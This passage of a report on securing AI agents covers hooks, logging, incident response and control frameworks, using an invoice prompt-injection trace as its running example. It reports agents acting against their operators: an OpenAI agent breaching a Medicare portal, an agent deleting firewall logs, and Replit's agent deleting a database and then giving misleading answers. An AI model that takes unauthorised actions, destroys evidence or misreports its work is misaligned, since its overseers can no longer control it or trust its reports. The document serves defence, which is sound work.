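TASK 7731  user: clerk 17    agent: accounts-payable
           request: "pay invoice 4417"
           model m-14, instructions v9, policy v22, payment tool v3.1

09:02:05  PLANNING         plan 1: read invoice, match purchase order,
                           pay account on file
09:02:11  PERCEPTION       read invoice 4417 (email attachment)
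                           trust: untrusted    model received: copy c-201
09:02:17  PLANNING         plan 2: adds "update supplier's bank account"
09:02:18  TOOL USE         update_supplier("Harlow Paper", "73120946")
                           verdict: deny (not in task token)
09:02:23  TOOL USE         pay("Harlow Paper", £1,240, "20458811")
                           verdict: allow    approval: not required
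                           result: scheduled for 18:00
09:02:30  SELF-EVALUATION  register check: account and amount match
                           retries: 0    decision: finish
09:02:30  ALERT            denied edit of supplier record, sent to security
```

The payment in this trace is correct, so the only signs of the attempted fraud are the revised plan and the refused call. A company that logged only completed actions would not learn that someone had sent it a malicious invoice.

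The trace shows that the plan changed six seconds after the agent opened the invoice, but not that the invoice caused the change. To test that, investigators can rerun the task with and without the suspect line, several times each because the model's output varies. This is a better test than asking the agent, but investigators can do it only if they know which versions were running and can still get them. A company that rents its model should ask how long the provider keeps old versions available.

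### Hooks in the agent's loop

To stop a bad step, software has to check it before it takes effect. A hook allows this by providing a fixed point at which the harness pauses, sends details of the current step to other software and waits for a decision. If there is a hook before every tool call and the harness enforces the decision, the hook is a policy enforcement point. The same hook can also write the trace.

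Microsoft argues that ordinary access control lacks the context to judge an agent's actions. An agent can safely use its Slack credential to post a meeting summary, but the same credential is dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Access control checks only whether the credential may call Slack, while a policy behind a hook can also depend on what the agent has read. Microsoft found that its customers had been building such checks themselves in prompts, application code and classifiers, where a security team has no single place to review them.

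Two separate projects, both abbreviated ACS, now each offer a common design for hooks. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, helped create the Agent Control Standard, which appeared in May 2026 and has since joined OWASP's project on generative AI security. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is still in public preview and is part of the company's toolkit for governing agents.

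| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Where it calls a policy | When the agent receives input, moves from planning to execution, calls a tool, runs code, stores a memory or starts a subagent | At start-up, on input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before final output, and at shutdown |
| Possible verdicts | Allow, deny, modify | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
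| What it records | Traces that extend OpenTelemetry and OCSF, two existing formats for monitoring data and security events | Decisions, reason codes, policy names and durations, without the content by default |
| If the policy check fails | The launch announcement does not specify | Deny |

The Standard's hook for storing memory is an advantage because a poisoned entry can last a long time. The Specification has no separate hook for memory and leaves memory to the surrounding software. If the agent saves memories through a tool, the tool-call hooks cover them. Otherwise, the developer has to add a check.

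Neither list has a hook specifically for self-evaluation. The closest in the Specification is the check before final output, where a company could require the external comparison with the supplier register before the agent reports success. The payment should already be on hold by then, because a denial after a tool call can keep a malicious result from reaching the model but can't reverse a transfer.

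"Modify" and "transform" let the policy change a step instead of blocking it, for example by removing personal details from an email. "Escalate" sends the step to an approver. Under the Specification, the step is blocked if no approval system is available. "Warn" lets the action go ahead, so it suits only actions that someone can safely review afterwards.

Microsoft illustrates its design with an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A configuration file, called a manifest, specifies one rule to check before each tool call. When the agent tries to email an outside address, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to the policy runtime, which applies the rule and returns "deny". Harnesses written in Python and Node.js can use the same file and get the same verdict.

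The Specification does not store information about earlier calls, so the harness has to send a complete snapshot each time, including any earlier steps that matter to the rule. For instance, a policy against paying accounts named in untrusted documents works only if the snapshot includes the origin of the account number. Microsoft calls the runtime deterministic because identical inputs produce identical verdicts, but those inputs can include the output of a classifier or judge model, which may differ the next time the model runs.

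The Specification denies every action when the check fails. This is the right default for payments, since a late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one. But a fault in the policy runtime then stops the agent's work, so the company needs a manual way to pay urgent bills. A company that adopts the Standard should switch off the policy service in a trial to see whether its agents stop.

The published arguments for both designs rely on their structure rather than on measured results. Microsoft's page quotes endorsements from partners such as IBM and KPMG, and its conformance tests check that versions for different programming languages return the same verdicts. The number of mistakes or attacks the hooks stop will depend mostly on the policies each company writes.

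### Live inventories

Responders also need to know which agents exist and what they can access. The Agent Control Standard includes an Agent Bill of Materials for this purpose. It extends formats companies already use to list their software's components, and it updates as the agent changes. A useful entry for the accounts-payable agent would list its model, instructions, tools, memory stores, credentials and permissions, along with the person responsible for it.

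The inventory has to be live because an agent's components can change between reviews, or during a task if the agent connects to a new tool. For example, when AWS replaced the compromised version of Amazon Q Developer, a company with a live inventory could have found every computer running version 1.84.0 with one search, while a list from the previous quarter would not have included that version.

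Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends cataloguing an AI system's credentials before an incident occurs. The catalogue should include service accounts, API keys, delegation tokens and the chains of trust between services. He also advises teams to map where data flows and document how the system fails, including where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour. This work is slow, and a team doing it during an attack will probably miss a credential.

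### Logs the agent cannot change

An agent should not be able to edit or delete the evidence about itself, as the patching agent described earlier did when it deleted the firewall logs. The harness, the policy service and the payment service should each send their own records to a separate store for which the agent has no credentials. The agent's comments can go into the trace, but only if they are labelled as the agent's own statements.

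A hash chain, like the one that links SentinelAgent's tokens, makes later changes visible. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry in the log and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, the store calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*( *h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ )

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. The store should regularly copy the latest hash to a system under someone else's control, so that nobody can rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain unnoticed.

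SANS, which trains security staff, includes this problem in a self-check on incident readiness. An organisation should be able to prove that its files are intact, not just report that it found no evidence of tampering. A hash chain can prove that a log entry has not changed since it arrived, but not that the entry was true or complete to begin with.

### The privacy cost of full logging

A complete trace contains everything the agent read, including bank details, private emails and staff names in the case of the accounts-payable agent. Anyone with access to the trace can read all of this, even if they are not allowed to open the original mailbox. Stored traces are also an attractive target for thieves.

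The Specification avoids much of this risk by leaving prompts, tool arguments, model output, secrets and personal data out of its records by default. But an investigator could then learn that a policy refused a call to the supplier database without learning which account number the agent had tried to enter, even though that number may be the best lead in a fraud case.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two stores. The first records the sequence of events without their content, and the security team can search it freely. The second holds the encrypted content, and an investigator needs a recorded reason and a colleague's approval to open it. Neither store should contain passwords or access keys. Where investigators only need to know whether two account numbers match, the first store can hold a keyed hash of each number, a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate. An ordinary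 hash would give little protection, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and a computer can try them all.

The company also has to decide when to delete the content. Deleting it after 30 days protects privacy but can remove evidence before the company discovers a breach. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach described below. If the company must delete the content early, it should keep the record of events and their order for longer, and suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

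### The October 2026 key practices

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that agents cause. The document's definition of a "super intelligence" (SI) agent covers any generative model with tools, including one that pays invoices.

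The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that they apply especially to models that are not yet on the market or have reduced safeguards, and may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt them.

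The right-hand column below applies each stage to the accounts-payable agent, as an illustration:

| Stage | Key practices | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Restrict its network access and rehearse a fraudulent payment |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Alert on any attempt to edit a supplier's record |
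| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Save the trace, hold payments and revoke tokens |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Fix the cause and test the agent without real money |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell Harlow Paper that someone has used its name |

Much of the preparation the agencies recommend is familiar, such as least privilege and an allow list for network access. Other parts reflect what highly capable agents can do. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, dedicate infrastructure to a single task where possible, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. They should write a control policy that matches defined scenarios with responses, and build systems to carry out those responses automatically. The agencies also recommend drills,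 severity scores and a channel through which affected outsiders can report a problem.

#### Which incidents count

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. OpenClaw's removal of another customer from the gym's waiting list would probably qualify if the agencies considered it significant. The invoice attack would instead be a conventional cybersecurity incident, because the document treats actions that result from prompt injection as instructed.

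The NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely than the joint document does, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That description could include prompt injection. Unlike the joint document, it also seems to leave out cases where an agent breaks its limits without affecting anything outside.

These distinctions help with statistics and finding the right fix, but they are of little use in the first hour of an incident. When the alert about the supplier's record arrives, nobody knows whether an attacker or the agent's own reasoning caused it. A company should respond the same way in both cases and classify the incident later.

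The document also covers near-misses, which could foreseeably have become control incidents but did not. They are worth investigating because they reveal a weakness before it does harm. An example would be an agent that tried to delete a shared file without being told to and failed only because the disk was read-only.

#### Detection

The NSA gives three examples of control incidents: an agent bypasses restrictions to contact unauthorised systems, moves sensitive data to unauthorised places, or exploits a vulnerability to gain access. Fixed rules can catch some of these, such as a connection to an unknown address. Others can be detected only by looking at several steps together. For example, reading a payroll file and uploading a report may each be normal, but an agent that does one straight after the other deserves attention.

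Alerts need priorities for the same reason approval requests do. An alert about a refused call to edit a supplier's record should reach a person within minutes, while one about a slow tool can wait for a daily summary. Monitoring can fail or be weakened, so the limits on tools, credentials and network access must work without it.

#### Shutdown

OpenAI's point that responders must both end the task and revoke its credentials leaves open what to do first. For the accounts-payable agent, a sensible order would be:

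1. The payment service holds every payment the agent has scheduled.
2. The authorisation server revokes the task's token and all tokens derived from it.
3. The harness stops the agent and its subagents and saves a copy of their memory and files.
4. Staff look for work the agent left behind, such as queued messages and scheduled jobs.

Holding the payments comes first because money could otherwise leave while staff are dealing with the agent. Saving a copy matters particularly on single-use infrastructure, which would otherwise destroy evidence when the task ends. gHale's summary puts collecting and analyzing evidence before shutdown, but the agencies advise applying the practices throughout an incident. Responders should not let a fraudulent payment continue while they finish an analysis.

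Someone also has to decide when stopping the agent is worth the disruption. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what a team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. Pausing the accounts-payable agent for an afternoon might delay a few bills, so even a weak alarm is enough reason to do it. An agent that assigns ambulances would need a tested replacement before anyone could switch it off as readily.

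#### Recovery

Restarting the agent with the same memory and permissions could repeat the incident. Staff should first remove anything the agent saved from the malicious invoice, restore altered supplier records and fix the weakness that allowed the attack. They can then run the invoice through the agent again with a dummy payment tool.

One clean replay is weak evidence that the agent is fixed, since even 100 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. The zero in Anthropic's browser test has the same limitation. The agent should therefore return with less authority at first, perhaps preparing payments for a clerk to release.

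### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an experimental model for internal use was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says the agent did not access individual records.

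Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
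| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the vulnerability exists |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after another incident in July at the AI company Hugging Face. Better live monitoring might have detected the breach sooner or stopped the agent.

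Reporting took at least another 29 days, and better monitoring would not have shortened that because OpenAI already knew about the breach. Services Australia could not fix the flaw during that time because nobody had reported it to the agency. After the email arrived, another nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its report was still inaccurate after the delay. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but it later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Early reports are often wrong, which is a reason to wait, but a short warning in August, marked as preliminary and followed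 by corrections, would have served Services Australia better.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, the company also conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident.

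The agent's actions are still partly in dispute. Bot Mutiny describes an analysis by the news site The Record, which found that the portal had allowed guest access since an upgrade in March 2025 and that the portal's own code sent visitors' queries to the guest service. If so, the agent may have used the site as it was built. The analysis came out before OpenAI's fuller account, so it does not cover the claim that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials. As of early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which could have settled much of the dispute.

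### What affected outsiders can expect

The key practices appeared after the breach and cover the steps that went badly, including coordination with affected parties and notice to government. But they are voluntary, and *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed.

The criticism is largely fair. The practices mainly serve the organisation running the agent, which holds the trace and can decide how much of it to share. A channel for outside reports helps only those who have already noticed a problem and worked out whose agent caused it. Services Australia had done neither before OpenAI emailed it. Bot Mutiny also notes that OpenAI has not published its full thresholds for telling an affected organisation.

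NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) shows that official work on these questions is at an early stage. It announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report's areas for future work include evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. Services Australia was none of these when the agent breached its portal, so dividing responsibilities among those three groups could still leave an organisation like it without a clear role.

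Organisations can prepare to some extent for a vendor's internal test breaching their systems, a case the SANS self-check covers. Their response plan should establish whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. They should first request the full trace and a promise not to delete it, because their own server logs will record what arrived but not what the agent was trying to do. They also need to read warnings promptly. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, but OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that its staff checked only once a day.

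## What do the main control frameworks require for agents?

A company that chooses its controls one at a time can use published frameworks to check for any it has missed, but these frameworks are very different kinds of documents. A company can follow a list of risks and still have nobody responsible for its agents. A certificate for good management does not guarantee that an agent will pay the right account.

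US federal agencies must apply NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. The other frameworks described here are voluntary, though a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists the most serious security risks of systems that plan and act, and suggests mitigations. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. It covers risks individually, so it helps a team identify what could go wrong with an agent but not how to organise a company around one.

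*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects most of the ten risks to real incidents. The examples below come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders. OWASP does not sort its risks by phase, so the last two columns are this report's judgement of where each failure mainly occurs and which domains protect against it.

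| Risk | Example | Phase | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A user wants a summary of an email thread, but a message in it makes the agent send the whole thread outside | Planning | Goal integrity |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent with orders to "clean old items" deletes valid records that an attacker has passed off as old | Tool use | Execution control |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A powerful GitHub token leaks to a lesser agent, and an attacker uses that agent to publish private code | Tool use | Agent identity |
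| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Malicious metadata makes a GitHub tool suggest harmful next steps, which the agent carries out | Tool use | Execution control |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Auto-GPT, an early agent, runs a script because a web page told it to | Tool use | Execution control |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Text planted in Gemini's long-term memory distorts its answers weeks later | Perception | Data protection |
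| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description, and other agents send it instructions | Perception | Agent identity, data protection |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and others shut down systems in response | Self-evaluation | Execution control, observability |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An agent assures a finance worker that a supplier payment meets policy, and the worker approves a fraud | Self-evaluation | Execution control |
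| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Replit's coding agent deletes a production database, then gives misleading answers about it | Planning | Goal integrity, observability |

Four of the ten risks belong mainly to tool use. Some placements are debatable, because a malicious tool can be in place before the agent perceives anything, and the Replit agent failed twice, first by inventing a maintenance task and then by hiding the result. The two risks under self-evaluation both concern another agent or a person trusting an agent's verdict. None of the ten deals specifically with an agent that sincerely approves its own bad work.

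The risks also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the compromise of Amazon Q as their example of tool misuse, but the attacker got in through AWS's release process, which fits the supply-chain entry at least as well. Which entry an incident belongs to matters little as long as a team checks its own agent against all ten.

The mitigations in Sotiropoulos's presentation cover all five control domains. They include validating content before it enters memory, signing the agent's goals, limiting tools, tying tokens to a single workflow and logging the origin of data. But they are stated briefly, and "strict tool scopes" doesn't specify which limits a team should build. It could mean that the accounts-payable agent may make any payment under £5,000, or that it may pay only approved invoices to accounts on file, which is far safer.

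An agent also has the ordinary weaknesses of a language model, which OWASP covers in a separate Top 10, so a team that builds an agent should read both lists. The 2025 edition of the language model list includes unbounded consumption of computing resources, which has no entry of its own among the agentic risks. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion for the 2026 edition. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, is now third in that list.

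### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 to help governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies decide how to use agents. The guidance is not legally binding, and its disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice.

The agencies divide the risks into five groups:

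- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. The procurement agent described earlier is their example.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from decisions made before the agent starts work, such as checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour risks** come from how the agent pursues its goal. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. This group also includes deception and abilities that nobody anticipated.
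- **Structural risks** come from the links between agents, tools and data. In one scenario, a small flaw makes several agents replan repeatedly and pass each other vague subtasks until resources run short. Some begin to invent results, which others accept as true. One then picks a malicious tool, which compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive data.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can establish what caused an outcome. If three agents share the work of approving a payment and each keeps its own partial log, an investigator may be unable to find the one that made the mistake.

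The groups describe causes rather than phases. The more than 100 recommendations are organized differently again, by the four stages of an agent's life cycle, with the main readers listed for each stage.

| Stage | Main readers | Examples of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of agents, and refuse any agent that is not in it |
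| Development | Developers and vendors | Test for loopholes with hostile inputs, and use standard tool descriptions without persuasive language |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Start with little access and extend it gradually, and run agents where they cannot write to logs |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Compare the agent's current objective with an approved one, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it |

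The guidance covers all four phases and all five domains, with the most detailed advice on identity and monitoring. It also covers self-evaluation more fully than OWASP's list. Besides the output checks described earlier, the agencies recommend flagging differences between what an agent says it intends to do and what it does. But the advice on any one phase is spread across the document. Advice on tool use, for example, appears under development (an allow list), deployment (explicit prohibitions) and operation (fresh proof of identity before each privileged call).

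The agencies' guidance varies in precision. An engineer could implement the rule about deleting logs in an afternoon, but "trust scoring mechanisms" for agents would take a research project. The agencies also require several agents to approve "moderate stakes" actions but don't define "moderate".

The most demanding recommendation comes in the introduction, where the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether a simpler solution would do. Read literally, this means the accounts-payable agent should not make payments, since it handles bank details and moves money. It could match invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments for a clerk to release. But the document also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents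 for riskier tasks than they advise.

The agencies also want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline, because agents are software running on computers and networks. This is sound advice, since a stolen password or an unpatched server can defeat every control on the agent itself. A company therefore needs a general catalogue of controls as well as advice about agents.

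### The AI Controls Matrix

The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance publishes one such catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, for AI systems that run in the cloud. Version 1.0 had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and many references still give the figure of 243. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, June 2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247. The matrix's domains are subject headings such as "Audit and Assurance" and do not correspond to the five control domains used here.

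The matrix is voluntary and pairs each control with whoever has to carry it out. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. This division suits agents well because few companies build every part themselves. If the payment company rents its model, the model provider has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but only the company can protect its supplier register.

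For each control, the spreadsheet lists its type, its owner, the lifecycle stage it applies to and the threats it addresses. The package also includes implementation and auditing guidelines and a questionnaire with 320 questions. A company can publish its own answers in the Alliance's STAR registry, or pay an outside auditor for a higher level of assurance. A buyer should check which of these a supplier has done, because no outside party has verified a self-assessment.

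The matrix covers many kinds of system, including agents. Its Model Security domain has 13 controls against threats such as poisoned models and unauthorised access. A separate control, AIS-15, protects perception by addressing prompt injection. But much of the matrix concerns the company around the agent. Bregkou compared the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and found 104 matrix controls with no counterpart in AIUC-1. Of these, 97 concern matters such as physical security, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards by design.

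The other seven include the prompt-injection control and incident response testing. Surprisingly, a certification for agents had no direct equivalent of the prompt-injection control, at least in the version from the second quarter of 2026. The Alliance made this comparison and has an interest in showing that its matrix adds something, so a company considering AIUC-1 should check the current text.

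A planned annex to the matrix, described in Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), may add more specific material. The Alliance intends to develop ways of validating its controls by the end of 2026, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and publish registry entries in the second half. The May announcement did not include the text of any control.

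### Two frameworks for managing AI risk

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, helps organisations identify and handle the risks of an AI system, including unfairness and harm to the public as well as security failures. It is voluntary, and its unit of analysis is an AI system in the setting where people use it. It has four functions, which would apply to the accounts-payable agent roughly as follows:

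1. **Govern.** The company names someone responsible for the agent and decides which kinds of task agents may do.
2. **Map.** It works out what the agent touches and who could suffer if it fails, including suppliers who never agreed to deal with one.
3. **Measure.** It tests how often a false bank account in an invoice changes a payment.
4. **Manage.** It decides whether that rate is acceptable and, if not, whether to add controls, reduce the agent's powers or withdraw it.

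These steps can apply to every phase and domain, but the framework specifies no particular control for any of them. A team could follow it conscientiously and still have to work out for itself that the payment service should check account numbers. In Bregkou's comparison, only 18 of the 247 controls in the Alliance's catalogue have a full counterpart in the AI RMF and its companion on generative AI, and 110 have none. She considers this intentional, because NIST leaves infrastructure details to SP 800-53. The comparison measures only how much of the Alliance's catalogue the AI RMF covers, not how well the AI RMF serves its own purpose.

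ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It is voluntary too, but an independent body can certify that an organisation meets it, and customers may ask for the certificate. Its requirements apply to the organisation, so for the payment agent, the company would have to assess the risks, assign responsibilities, keep records, run internal audits and correct any problems it found.

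Such requirements help a good deal when nobody has reviewed an agent since its launch, but much less when its owner has approved a bad design. An auditor who certifies the management system confirms that the company has a process for deciding how its agents may pay suppliers, but doesn't confirm that the agent will resist the hidden line. ISO/IEC 42001 does include high-level control objectives, and Bregkou finds a full counterpart there for 145 of the Alliance's 247 controls. She recommends using the matrix to turn those objectives into practical measures.

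### SP 800-53 and its planned overlays

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. It sorts the controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC), audit (AU) and incident response (IR). Federal agencies start from a baseline, which is a standard set of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, then adapt it to the specific system. Companies can choose to use the same catalogue.

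Much of the catalogue already fits agents. AC-6, the least-privilege control, applies to users and to processes that act on their behalf, such as the accounts-payable agent. Many controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-11, for example, requires the organisation to keep audit records for a period that it sets, but the catalogue contains no guidance on how long an investigator might need the trace of an agent's work.

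A control overlay does part of this adaptation in advance for one kind of system. It selects the relevant controls, fills in some of the blanks and explains what each control means in that setting. An invented entry for a single agent might read:

```
AC-6  LEAST PRIVILEGE
Catalogue:  allow only the access that assigned tasks require
Overlay:    grant access for each task, not for the agent in general
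            end it when the task ends
            text from an outside document cannot extend it
```

The catalogue's requirement stays the same. With the overlay, agencies don't each have to work out the last three lines themselves, and auditors have something more definite to check.

NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI in a concept paper in August 2025. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that each would address risks to a model's training, deployment and outputs, and that the work would build on the AI RMF. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases:

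- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on an LLM
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

According to DHInsights, the single-agent overlay is meant for systems such as company copilots and coding assistants. The accounts-payable agent would fall under this overlay, but if it used a second agent to read invoices, the multi-agent overlay would apply instead.

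That page, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026, has no public draft of either agent overlay. The only overlay text it links to is an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that make forecasts or classifications, such as credit scoring), which NIST released for discussion in January. Until the agent overlays appear, organisations have to adapt the catalogue themselves. One starting point is Patil's mapping of 20 controls to SentinelAgent, although it contains errors.

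NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and US executive agencies now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead. The new term does not imply that a system exceeds human ability, and the renamed project still covers ordinary predictive models. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST also left its earlier documents unaltered, so a search for US guidance needs both terms.

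### Attack techniques and design patterns

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used equivalent for conventional cyberattacks. Its use is voluntary. Security teams use it to plan tests and to describe incidents in common terms. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for threat modelling, but warned in May that ATLAS and OWASP's list for LLM applications focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss some attacks unique to agents.

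Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* is a discussion paper, so it has no legal force either. Its most useful contribution is to link the way developers arrange an agent's work to the attacks that arrangement makes easier. In a loop, injected instructions can build up from one turn to the next. If several agents work in parallel, one tainted result can spoil the combined answer. If a central coordinator reads untrusted data and also controls sensitive tools, an attacker who deceives it gains a great deal. The choice of design is therefore a security decision, which a team has to make before most catalogues become relevant.

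The paper draws on a survey of government agencies and companies. Many of their agents start with read-only access and gain narrow rights to make changes once they have proved reliable. According to the paper, there are so many recommendations that it is hard to tell which apply to a given system.

### Combining frameworks for the payment agent

A team can use a risk list to find the failures that matter, a control catalogue to choose measures against them, and a runtime specification to enforce those measures while the agent works. OWASP presents the Agent Control Standard as extending its risk guidance into practical enforcement. OWASP also offers a crosswalk that connects its guidance with other frameworks, which can save teams some of the work of matching them.

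Before any of this, the company should answer the question raised by the Five Eyes guidance: does the agent need the power to pay? Suppose it decides that the agent may pay approved invoices below a fixed sum. The team then takes the hidden line in Harlow Paper's invoice and works across the table:

| What could happen (OWASP) | Control (SP 800-53) | Rule at runtime | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01: the line adds an edit to the supplier's record | AC-6, least privilege | Before a tool call, refuse any such edit in a payment task | Submit the invoice and confirm that the edit fails |
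| ASI02: the agent pays the attacker's account with its ordinary payment tool | SI-10, input validation | Before a tool call, compare the account with the supplier register | Propose a payment to the attacker's account |
| ASI06: the agent saves a note that Harlow Paper has changed banks | AC-4, information flow | Before saving a memory, reject bank details from any document | Start a new session and look for the note |
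| ASI09: the agent assures a clerk that it has verified the new account | AC-5, separation of duties | Before the first payment to a new account, require confirmation by a second person | Have one clerk attempt both steps |

In the second row, OWASP's entry warns that an agent can do harm with a tool it is authorised to use. SI-10 requires the organisation to check that inputs are valid but does not mention bank accounts, so the team has to set the rule that an account number is valid only if it matches the register. The runtime specification provides a point where that rule can be applied before every payment, regardless of what the model inferred from the invoice.

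Leaving out any of the three causes a different problem. Without the risk list, the team might check only that the account number has eight digits, which would technically be input validation. Without the runtime specification, the team could write the rule as a sentence in the agent's prompt. Without the catalogue, the team would probably miss controls outside the agent's loop, such as backups (CP-9) and incident response testing (IR-3).

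The third row is easiest to enforce with the Agent Control Standard, because of its hook for storing memory.

A company outside the US government could instead use the AI Controls Matrix as its catalogue, especially if its customers already ask for the Alliance's questionnaire. Google's SAIF map could serve as a shorter risk list, though it includes only two risks for agents. ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF would be the overarching framework, and either would give the company a reason to assign the table an owner and revisit it when someone connects the agent to a new tool.

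The four rows are only part of a security plan. The same team would also need to go through the other six OWASP risks, then search the catalogue for controls that none of the ten had suggested. It should also record why it rejected a control, because the reason may stop being true. For example, the team can skip the third row if the agent has no memory, but it would need to reconsider if a software update added memory.

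### The frameworks compared

The phases and domains in the last column are again a judgement, since none of these frameworks uses the same divisions.

| Framework | Purpose | Legal force | Unit of analysis | How specific | Phases and domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Name the main risks | Voluntary | A risk | Ten risks with short mitigations | All phases, mostly tool use; all domains |
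| Five Eyes guidance | Advise on adopting agents | Advisory | An agent system at each stage of its life | Over 100 recommendations, few thresholds | All phases and domains; most detail on identity and observability |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Secure and audit cloud AI | Voluntary, with optional audit | A control and its owner | 247 control objectives | Mostly the systems around the agent; one control for prompt injection |
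| NIST AI RMF | Manage the risks of AI | Voluntary | An AI system in its setting | General outcomes | All in principle, none in detail |
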